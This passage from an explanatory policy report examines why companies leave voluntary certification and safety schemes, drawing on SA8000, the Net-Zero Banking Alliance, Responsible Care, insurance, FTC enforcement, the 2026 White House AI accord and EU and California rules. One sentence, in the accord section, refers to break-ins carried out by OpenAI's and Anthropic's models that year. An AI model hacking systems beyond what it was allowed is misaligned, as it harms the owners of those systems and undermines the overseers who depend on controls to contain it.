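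The interviews help to explain this. One manager recalled that when the company joined, it was the only one in its market with such a certificate, and that competitors then adopted similar policies. Another company needed dedicated staff to inspect suppliers. At a third, workers went on strike against the limits on overtime because they wanted the income. A fourth had thought some business partners required SA8000, but it lost no customers when it left.

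The researchers also had outside ratings of how about 40% of the companies treated their workers. These ratings rose after companies joined and fell after they left. This is the study's most troubling result because the standard seems to have changed how companies behaved, and the workers it was meant to protect were probably treated worse once their employers gave it up.

The study covers only listed companies, and it measures profits for whole companies even though certificates often apply to individual sites. The researchers screened out mergers, plant closures and other events that could have distorted the results. Still, a company that drops an expensive standard may be cutting other costs in the same year, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using its accounts. The two measures that improved also overlap, because both depend on operating profit.

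Leaving SA8000 raised profits while leaving ISO 9001 had no measurable effect, probably because SA8000 forbids things companies would otherwise do. Safety requirements that delay a model or restrict what customers can do with it resemble SA8000 in this respect. If an AI scheme changes what companies do, its operators should therefore expect participants to gain financially by leaving, at least for a year or two, unless buyers or governments respond.

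The companies that left SA8000 were also in faster-changing and more competitive industries than those that stayed. A 2023 study by Joseph Clougherty and Michał Grajek found that radically innovative organisations were more likely to lose quality certificates than those that innovate in small steps. AI developers are radically innovative and work in a fast-changing, competitive industry.

Other parts of this evidence apply less well to AI. Hardly anyone notices when a small Portuguese manufacturer gives up ISO 9001, whereas newspapers would report Anthropic or OpenAI leaving a safety scheme. Company accounts are also a poor guide to safety, because serious accidents are rare. If leaving a scheme doubled an AI company's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%, we would expect about three accidents in the first year among 136 companies that left, instead of one or two. No study could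 reliably detect that difference, so one company's year without an accident is very weak evidence that leaving was safe.

### How one exit can empty a scheme

So far each company has decided for itself whether to stay in a scheme, but the decision depends partly on how many others stay. A company loses less business by keeping a safeguard if its rivals keep it too, and a certification mark is better known when many companies hold it.

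Suppose a scheme has ten members, and each stays only while membership, including itself, is high enough. The most demanding firm needs all ten members, the next needs nine, and so on down to a firm that would stay alone. With ten members, everyone is satisfied. Now the least demanding firm leaves for an outside reason, perhaps because a new owner closes its AI business. Membership falls to nine, so the firm that needs ten leaves. That leaves eight, so the firm that needs nine leaves, and the exits continue until no members remain.

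Changing one firm's requirement can stop further withdrawals. If the firm that needed nine members needs only seven, the first two exits happen as before and membership falls to eight. That is enough for every remaining firm, including the one that needs eight, so membership stays at eight.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd may riot when a similar one doesn't. It also means that if one scheme collapses and another loses two members, an outside observer can't conclude that the first had less committed members in general, since nine of the ten firms were identical in the two schemes.

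It also matters who leaves first. In the original group of ten, an exit has these effects:

| First firm to leave | Members at the end |
|---|---|
| The one that needs 10 members | 9 |
| The one that needs 7 | 6 |
| The one that needs 4 | 3 |
| The one that needs 1 | 0 |

Losing the most loyal member destroys the scheme, while losing the most reluctant one does almost no harm, because no one else was counting on more than nine. The model suggests that operators, who tend to spend their time persuading whoever threatens to leave, should worry at least as much about the members that never complain.

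An operator can't see these numbers, and members have a reason to exaggerate them if that wins concessions. But it can build in some slack by recruiting an eleventh member, so that any single departure would leave ten, which is enough for everybody. The notice period also helps, because if the operator recruits a replacement within the 90 days, membership never drops below ten and nobody else has to reconsider. However, other members may use the same 90 days to prepare their own exits.

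The model also helps to set the terms for return. Suppose everyone has left and the loyal firm then comes back. If the others apply the same conditions as before, the firm that needs two members can rejoin, then the firm that needs three, and the whole scheme recovers. But if rejoining is so expensive or embarrassing that each of the others now wants one more member than it used to, the firm that once needed two needs three. Its joining would make only two, so the scheme stays at one member. Even a small penalty for returning can therefore prevent a recovery. Charging returning companies only for the normal assessment seems the best compromise, because readmitting them without one would let companies leave temporarily whenever a requirement became inconvenient.

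### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a recent example of a voluntary scheme that lost members quickly. It was set up in 2021 with United Nations backing, and its member banks committed to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to TerraDaily.

Banks began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Six major American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the alliance issued new guidance giving banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). A summary by illuminem describes this as relaxing the commitment to limit warming to 1.5°C.

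The alliance closed even after loosening its rules. UNEP FI (2025) announced that the steering group had asked members on 27 August to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. The alliance paused its activities during the vote. On 3 October, the alliance announced that members had agreed and that it would stop operating immediately.

The order of departures is only weak evidence for the ten-firm model, although it resembles the model's pattern. In a pure cascade, each company leaves because others have left. Here, many members faced the same outside pressure, since Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law. Banks could have left one after another without reacting to each other, because the pressure reached them at different times. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether banks that faced no such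 pressure also left, and what they said in private about the earlier exits.

The alliance's experience suggests that other operators should find out why participants are leaving before changing any requirement. If a bank's lawyers object to membership itself, a more flexible climate target does not resolve their objection. Loosening the rules then weakens the scheme for the members that wanted it, without giving the others a reason to stay. AI companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product may face similar antitrust allegations, so they should resolve the legal question before anyone signs.

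Losing one large member can also weaken a scheme more than losing a typical member. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a sister scheme for investment firms, suspended its activities in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. ESG Dive (2025) reports both closures and says banks would spend the following six to twelve months working out how to continue the alliance's work.

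The guidance for setting climate targets stayed online, and any bank can use it. This arrangement is stable because it has no members who could leave, but customers can no longer look up which banks have promised to follow the guidance.

An alliance of this kind can close immediately because it has no certificates in circulation, but a certification scheme needs to close gradually. It should first stop issuing certificates, then keep testing products until the last certificate expires, and leave the register online with a clear closing date. This takes at most a year with 12-month certificates. With the three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001 it could take three years, and the operator would need enough reserves to pay for checks after new fees stop. If another body is willing to take over the standard, participants should learn before the closure whether that body will accept their certificates.

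### What became of the first AI certification programmes

Many schemes never get far enough to lose members. When Cihon and colleagues examined seven AI certification programmes and proposals in May 2021, only two had opened.

Malta's scheme was the more ambitious. The government launched it in the summer of 2020 with a dedicated regulator to run it. Applicants had to build in a "harness" to control how the system behaved when it failed, and a "forensic node" that logged its activity and stayed physically in Malta. The regulator was to review each application, and an accredited auditor was to confirm the result. Cihon and colleagues considered the programme highly feasible because of the regulator's expertise, but nearly a year after the launch no one had applied. A capable regulator evidently doesn't help much if companies see no reason to pay for the extra engineering.

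The other was Elements of AI, a Finnish online course that gives a certificate to people who complete most of its exercises. More than 500,000 people had signed up by 2021, and the total later passed a million. The course is free and has few requirements, so its success is weak evidence about demand for product certificates.

IEEE, an engineering association, first developed its quality mark for transparent, accountable and unbiased AI systems under the name Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. At that stage, it had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. It later launched the programme as CertifAIEd, so anyone who looks only for the original name could easily conclude that the programme had ended.

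Denmark's labelling programme for IT security and responsible use of data launched as the D-seal in September 2021. Its founders included industry associations and the Danish Consumer Council. In the plans that Cihon and colleagues saw, a single organisation funded by certification fees would set criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. This is much the same conflict of interest that critics now see in AIUC-1.

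The European Commission's 2020 white paper suggested a voluntary label for low-risk AI and compulsory outside assessment for high-risk AI. The AI Act of 2024 made assessment of high-risk systems compulsory but lets the developers of most of them assess themselves. For other systems, it encourages voluntary codes of conduct instead of the label. A voluntary scheme can therefore disappear because a government adopts part of it, and that part may be less strict than originally planned.

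Australia's Turing Certification was still only a proposal in 2021. Alan Finkel, then the country's chief scientist, had suggested in 2018 that auditors should certify both AI companies and their low-risk products, partly on the model of Fairtrade. The latest public discussion of the scheme dated from 2019, and it lost its best-known advocate when Finkel left office at the end of 2020. The seventh programme was the Canadian executive course, which had not yet run.

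Most of these programmes expected buyers or employers to create demand. That is also the hope behind AIUC-1, which has the advantage of launching after companies had begun to buy AI agents in large numbers. A buyer who finds an unfamiliar AI certificate can learn a lot by asking the operator how many it has issued and when it issued the latest.

### The 2023 White House pledges under a new president

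A scheme can also outlast the administration that created it. President Biden's White House collected the 2023 pledges. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, but the pledges were not part of that order and did not end with it. According to their text, the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so by that wording the pledges still apply.

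In practice, the companies' voluntary commitments lost their sponsor when the Biden administration left office. That administration had set up no monitoring, and the next one had even less reason to check promises made to its predecessor. It kept the US AI Safety Institute, through which OpenAI and Anthropic had shared information with the government, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

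It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such a pledge is still in force. In March 2025, for example, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section to make this clear. Without a watchdog comparing versions of the page, outsiders might have missed the deletion or taken it for a withdrawal.

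Sixteen companies signed the 2023 pledges, and the accord that Trump's White House announced in September 2026 has six signatories. Signing the accord does not settle whether a company's earlier pledge still holds, and the companies that signed only the 2023 pledges have not had even that occasion to reconsider them. Anyone tracking the pledges could ask all sixteen whether they still consider themselves bound and publish the replies with their dates.

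## Attaching consequences that keep participants in

In the two-company game, a penalty above 1 was enough to make both companies keep the safety rule. A real scheme needs someone to impose that penalty, such as customers, insurers, fellow members, a consumer protection agency or a legislature. For more than a decade, the US chemical industry ran a large environmental and safety programme with almost no penalties. Its plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could measure how well the programme worked.

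### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

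*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with more than 100 management practices and no pollution limits. It required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any set amount, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the trade association that ran the programme called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

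King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They measured performance in three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the amount that a plant may spill before it has to notify the authorities. That amount is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A release of 10 pounds of the former therefore counts as much as 50,000 pounds of the latter.
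2. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's *relative emissions* are its actual emissions minus this estimate, so a positive figure means that it is dirtier than comparable plants.
3. They averaged each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to belong, which is the same adverse selection that Edelman found among TRUSTe's customers. King and Lenox suggest that this is because a member can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice, which is most useful to a company that expects accidents. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association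 programmes in 2003 and concluded that explicit sanctions help keep poor performers from joining.

Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier.

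The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, but members did not. King and Lenox wonder whether the programme turned campaigners' attention to non-members. If so, it did some good, but only among companies that had not promised to improve.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. They relied on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, Dow's Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's emissions are then better evidence of the effect of membership.

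The study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. When the researchers compared members' plants with statistically equivalent ones, they found no advantage from membership. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, by 7–9%, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%. Without that matching, members appeared to do better, with this pollution falling by 11.8% a year at their plants and 2.6% at others. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another owned by the same company, which is debatable. Still, neither of the two studies, which used different methods, found the improvement that the programme promised.

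### What outside certification changed

The industry at first resisted this research, then responded to it. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

This let researchers test outside certification on its own by comparing how members' and non-members' results changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number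 or severity of plant accidents.

| Study | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Did members improve faster than others? | No, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 plants, 1988–2001 | Did membership reduce pollution relative to plant size? | No, and it may have increased it |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Did compulsory certification reduce emissions? | No discernible effect |
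| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Did compulsory certification reduce accidents? | No significant effect |

Andrew King himself took a more favourable view of the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining companies. He adds that later research seems to show a positive effect, in that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article he cites appeared in 2005, too early to measure the effect of the certification requirement, which began that year. The studies covering the years after 2005 are better evidence.

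The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party checks and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme contributed to the decline.

Honest auditing reduced pollution in Gujarat, but Responsible Care certification apparently did not in the United States. One likely reason is that Gujarat's auditors measured chimney emissions, while Responsible Care's certifiers check a management system. Another is that Gujarat's regulator could close the worst plants once it had accurate readings. Outside checking seems to change behaviour mainly when somebody is ready to act on the results, which is a reason to doubt that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will make AI safer by itself.

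### Expelling a member

Expulsion is the one penalty a scheme can impose without outside help, and it works only if the company values what it would lose. Jennifer Nash, writing for the US National Academies, points out that companies can enjoy many benefits of a trade association without belonging to it. If the association persuades Congress to drop a tax on chemicals, for example, non-members stop paying it too.

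The association is also reluctant to expel members. If it does, it loses the member's fees, and the worst performer in the industry no longer has to follow the rules, while its accidents still damage everyone else's reputation. An expulsion, like a voluntary exit, can also lead other members to leave.

Competition law is a further obstacle, because companies that expel a rival may be trying to reduce competition. *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, which Pitofsky wrote when he chaired the FTC, warns that the authorities would not accept "self-regulation" designed to exclude innovative rivals. It also says that clear and fair procedures help prevent abuse, and that overly rigid antitrust rules should not block well-meant schemes. An AI scheme should therefore publish the grounds for expulsion in advance and have people with no stake in a competing company decide each case, so that OpenAI and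 Google DeepMind, for example, would not vote on whether to expel xAI.

The American nuclear industry found a way around much of this. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assesses the safety of its members' plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute did not have to punish members itself because it could report them to a regulator with the power to do so.

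King and Lenox cite researchers who consider this scheme highly successful, though they note that it had fewer members than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition between them. AI developers compete fiercely, so they would be more reluctant to give an industry body damaging information. Still, a scheme's contract can easily include a duty to report serious unfixed problems to a regulator, which doesn't require the other members to condemn a rival.

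Responsible Care could do little to penalize its members, so why careful companies stayed is a puzzle. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* suggests that they stay to preserve a generally useful institution, even though others take advantage of it. King and Lenox similarly argue that a company as closely tied to the industry's reputation as DuPont may gain enough from improving that reputation to pay for the improvement alone. Such members can keep a scheme going for decades even if it doesn't change what the others do.

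### Customers and public procurement

Customers can make a certificate a condition of buying. Suppose an AI company has annual sales of $100 million, keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, and makes 5% of its sales to customers who insist on a certificate. The certificate then protects $1 million of profit a year. The company will pay $300,000 for an audit to keep it, but it won't accept a safety requirement that delays a product and costs it $2 million. If those customers accounted for 20% of sales, the certificate would protect $4 million and the company would accept the delay.

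Governments are well placed to raise that share because they buy so much. US federal agencies must generally buy efficient products, such as those with the Energy Star label, where they exist. Texas requires its agencies to use cloud services certified under the state programme that covers Claude. A manufacturer may adopt a standard for its whole range so that it can sell to the government, which also benefits other customers.

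Pressure from buyers is weakest where the product is hardest to replace. A customer that needs the best available coding model may have only two or three choices, and if none of them is certified, the customer will probably drop its demand. Buyers should therefore start by requiring certification for products that have several comparable suppliers, such as customer-service agents, and extend the requirement to other products from there.

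Buyers also tend to check whether a company has a certificate, not how it got one. This creates demand for the easiest audit, as the allegations against Delve illustrate. A contract can reduce the problem by naming acceptable certifiers, requiring the company to tell the customer if its certificate is suspended, and letting the customer leave without penalty if the certificate ends.

A government may also use its buying power to get fewer safeguards. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of Claude as a warning that officials can abuse such leverage. Procurement supports a safety scheme only while the officials in charge of buying want safety. A requirement written into a statute or a published purchasing rule is harder for a new minister to reverse than a preference in individual contracts.

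### Insurance

An insurer can charge less for a certified product or refuse to insure an uncertified one. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, and meeting a standard would halve that chance. Expected annual claims would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to $100,000. If certification costs $60,000, the company gains from any discount above that amount, even if no customer asks to see the certificate.

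Insurance has an advantage over most other penalties because it affects the company every year. The premium is due whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a fine or reputational damage comes only after somebody discovers a problem. The insurer can also adjust the premium gradually, whereas a scheme can usually only keep or expel a member.

An insurance discount for certification depends on the certificate predicting fewer claims, but insurers have very little experience of claims against AI agents. They also have to allow for models that change during a policy. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may prefer not to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

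Such exclusions could help certification. When ordinary business insurance no longer covers a chatbot's mistakes, the chatbot's owner has to buy separate cover. The specialist insurer can ask for a certificate first, which is roughly how AIUC's business works.

Insurance is least effective against the largest dangers, because a company has no financial reason to insure against more than it can lose. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so the premium for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon will reflect only a small part of the possible harm. Insurance is much better suited to agents that issue refunds or give advice, because their losses are small enough to pay and happen often enough for insurers to count them.

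### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive claim

In the United States, a company can break the law by lying about a safety measure that no law required. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices in trade, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. A developer doesn't have to hire an outside auditor, but if it falsely tells customers that one checks its models, the agency can bring a case.

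The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. Facebook accepted an order to stop misrepresenting its practices and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but can seek penalties once the company is under an order. The threat is therefore serious for repeat offenders and fairly mild for everyone else, as TRUSTe's small payment suggests.

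For AI safety promises the power has several gaps:

- It works best on statements of fact. "An independent firm tested this model before release" is true or false, while "we take safety seriously" gives the agency almost nothing to disprove.
- A company can avoid the charge by changing its promise openly. Anthropic removed its general duty to pause from its policy and said so, which makes it hard to argue that it misled anyone about its later conduct.
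- The agency protects customers. A promise about preventing a catastrophe mainly concerns people who never bought the product, so the FTC would still have to show that it mattered to those who did.
- Somebody has to discover the breach, and a company's security or internal use of its models is mostly hidden.

If only precise promises carry legal risk, a company's lawyers will recommend vague ones. A scheme can counter this by setting precise wording and requiring every participant to publish it unchanged.

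On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others across the AI industry. The inquiry may lead to no case, and confirming it is not the same as accusing a company of deception. But the developers have to take seriously the possibility that officials will compare their published frameworks with their internal records.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

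The accord that Trump and six companies signed the day before illustrates what the FTC could and could not enforce. The National Law Review describes it as a one-page document with four layers of checks.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open | Could an outsider prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | What counts as "robust" | Rarely |
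| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | The team's size, budget and power to stop a release | Only if there is no team |
| External auditor | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Who qualifies, who chooses and pays them, what they test, who sees the report | If there is no auditor, yes; if the audit is poor, probably not |
| Board committee | To have an independent committee receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | What it must do about a serious finding | Only if there is no committee |

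The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no auditors and sets no deadlines for the four layers, and no federal agency supervises it.

The clause on unintended hacking is the most topical after that year's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But another break-in would not clearly breach the accord, because the companies promised controls designed to prevent it, and controls can fail. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that the controls were poor, which only an insider or the auditor could know.

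Supporters see the accord as a flexible start. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose an auditor without government licensing, and thinks the FTC could have enough power to punish companies that break their promises because the promises are public. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have working controls and independent tests will go out of date more slowly than detailed technical rules. It finds one sentence near the end most interesting, which says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On this reading, the companies are trying out an arrangement that Congress can later make compulsory.

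A more sceptical reading is that the signatories promised to do what they were already doing. Business Standard notes that AI developers already evaluate their own models and attack them to find faults. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. For a company in that position, the first, second and fourth layers may require little more than relabelling existing documents.

Which of the two readings is right depends on the external auditor. Regular outside checks of whether a company's controls work would be new for at least some of the six, and they are the layer that could uncover something the company would prefer to hide. But under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody has to publish the results. Gujarat's auditors had the same conflict of interest, though they at least had a defined set of pollutants to measure. Unless the signatories agree on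 who may audit and what the audit must cover, the sceptical reading looks more accurate.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledges. They faced no obvious consequence for not signing, which suggests that the accord puts little pressure on companies to stay.

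The Cato Institute points out that a new developer that never signs has no obligations under the accord, and that the current signatories may not remain the leading companies. A court might eventually treat the four layers as normal industry practice and find a company negligent for ignoring them. That would extend the accord to non-signatories, but only after somebody suffered harm, sued and won. It is also unclear whether a good audit would protect a company from government action, so a cautious company cannot tell what it would gain by paying for a thorough one.

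### Europe's code of practice

The European Union tied its voluntary code of practice for AI to a binding law from the beginning. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and the code describes in detail how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with industry and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

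Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, and the Commission concentrates on whether the company follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't make a company immune, since the legal presumption of compliance comes only with formal European standards, which will replace the code when they exist.

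The maximum fine for breaching the Act is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could face a fine of up to €6 billion, while one with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Leaving the code is not in itself grounds for a fine. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could start to impose fines in August 2026, a year after the duties began.

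A company that leaves an ordinary scheme no longer has to meet a requirement that has become expensive, but one that leaves the European code keeps the legal duty and loses the easiest way to prove it has met it. Meta's refusal to sign shows that some companies will accept that trade, though Meta is still bound by the law. One company's exit is also less likely to lead to others, because rivals that leave the code still have the same basic legal duties as those that stay.

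Updating the code is easier than amending the Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office the job of encouraging reviews of the code, especially as new standards emerge. But signatories have to accept each revision or leave, so the AI Office may hesitate to add anything a large signatory opposes. Even if it gives way, the Act's general duties limit how far it can weaken the code.

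### Rewarding participants in court

A law can also leave certification voluntary but give certified companies an advantage when they are sued. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Such a defence could be very valuable to developers, at no cost to the state.

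Responsible Care suggests a danger in protecting certified companies from lawsuits. The protection is worth most to the companies most likely to cause harm. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of facing a $100 million claim and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. If a certificate blocks the claim, it saves the careless developer $5 million on average and the careful one $500,000. If the certificate costs $1 million, only the careless developer has a reason to buy it.

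Strict assessment would deter the careless developer. If the certifier passes careless developers only one time in ten, the expected saving from applying falls to $500,000, which is less than the $1 million price. But the careful developer still has no reason to pay that much, so the scheme would also need a lower price or customers who ask for the certificate. A state that offers this reward without first making sure that assessors are strict would probably attract careless companies, and it would leave the people they injure with a weaker claim against them.

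California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This addresses a gap, since almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor enrolled. AB 1405 and SB 813 make more sense together, because the justification for SB 813's legal protection depends on the quality of the audit behind it. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so anyone who plans to rely on either bill will need to check its current text.

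### When law takes over the promise

The threat of regulation often brings companies into a scheme. It helped create Responsible Care, whose founders wanted to restore public trust and avoid costly rules. A credible threat also puts pressure on non-members, which may partly explain why the whole chemical industry became cleaner while members did no better than others. But joining a scheme can be enough to remove the threat. Once legislators believe that an industry is regulating itself, companies have less reason to keep up their efforts, and the public may end up without either regulation or the promised improvement.

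Legislators can avoid this by turning the promises into law, as California has done for frontier safety frameworks. Since January 2026, its SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework and follow it if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so trackers no longer have to rely on embarrassment alone to hold large developers to their commitments.

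However, the company still writes the framework and can change it without anyone's permission, though it must publish any significantly changed version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore drop a requirement that becomes inconvenient, and outsiders may learn of this only afterward. The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered, compared with the European maximum of 3%. A company that expects to earn more than $1 million from an early release might decide to pay, although it would also have to explain to its customers why it broke its commitment and the law.
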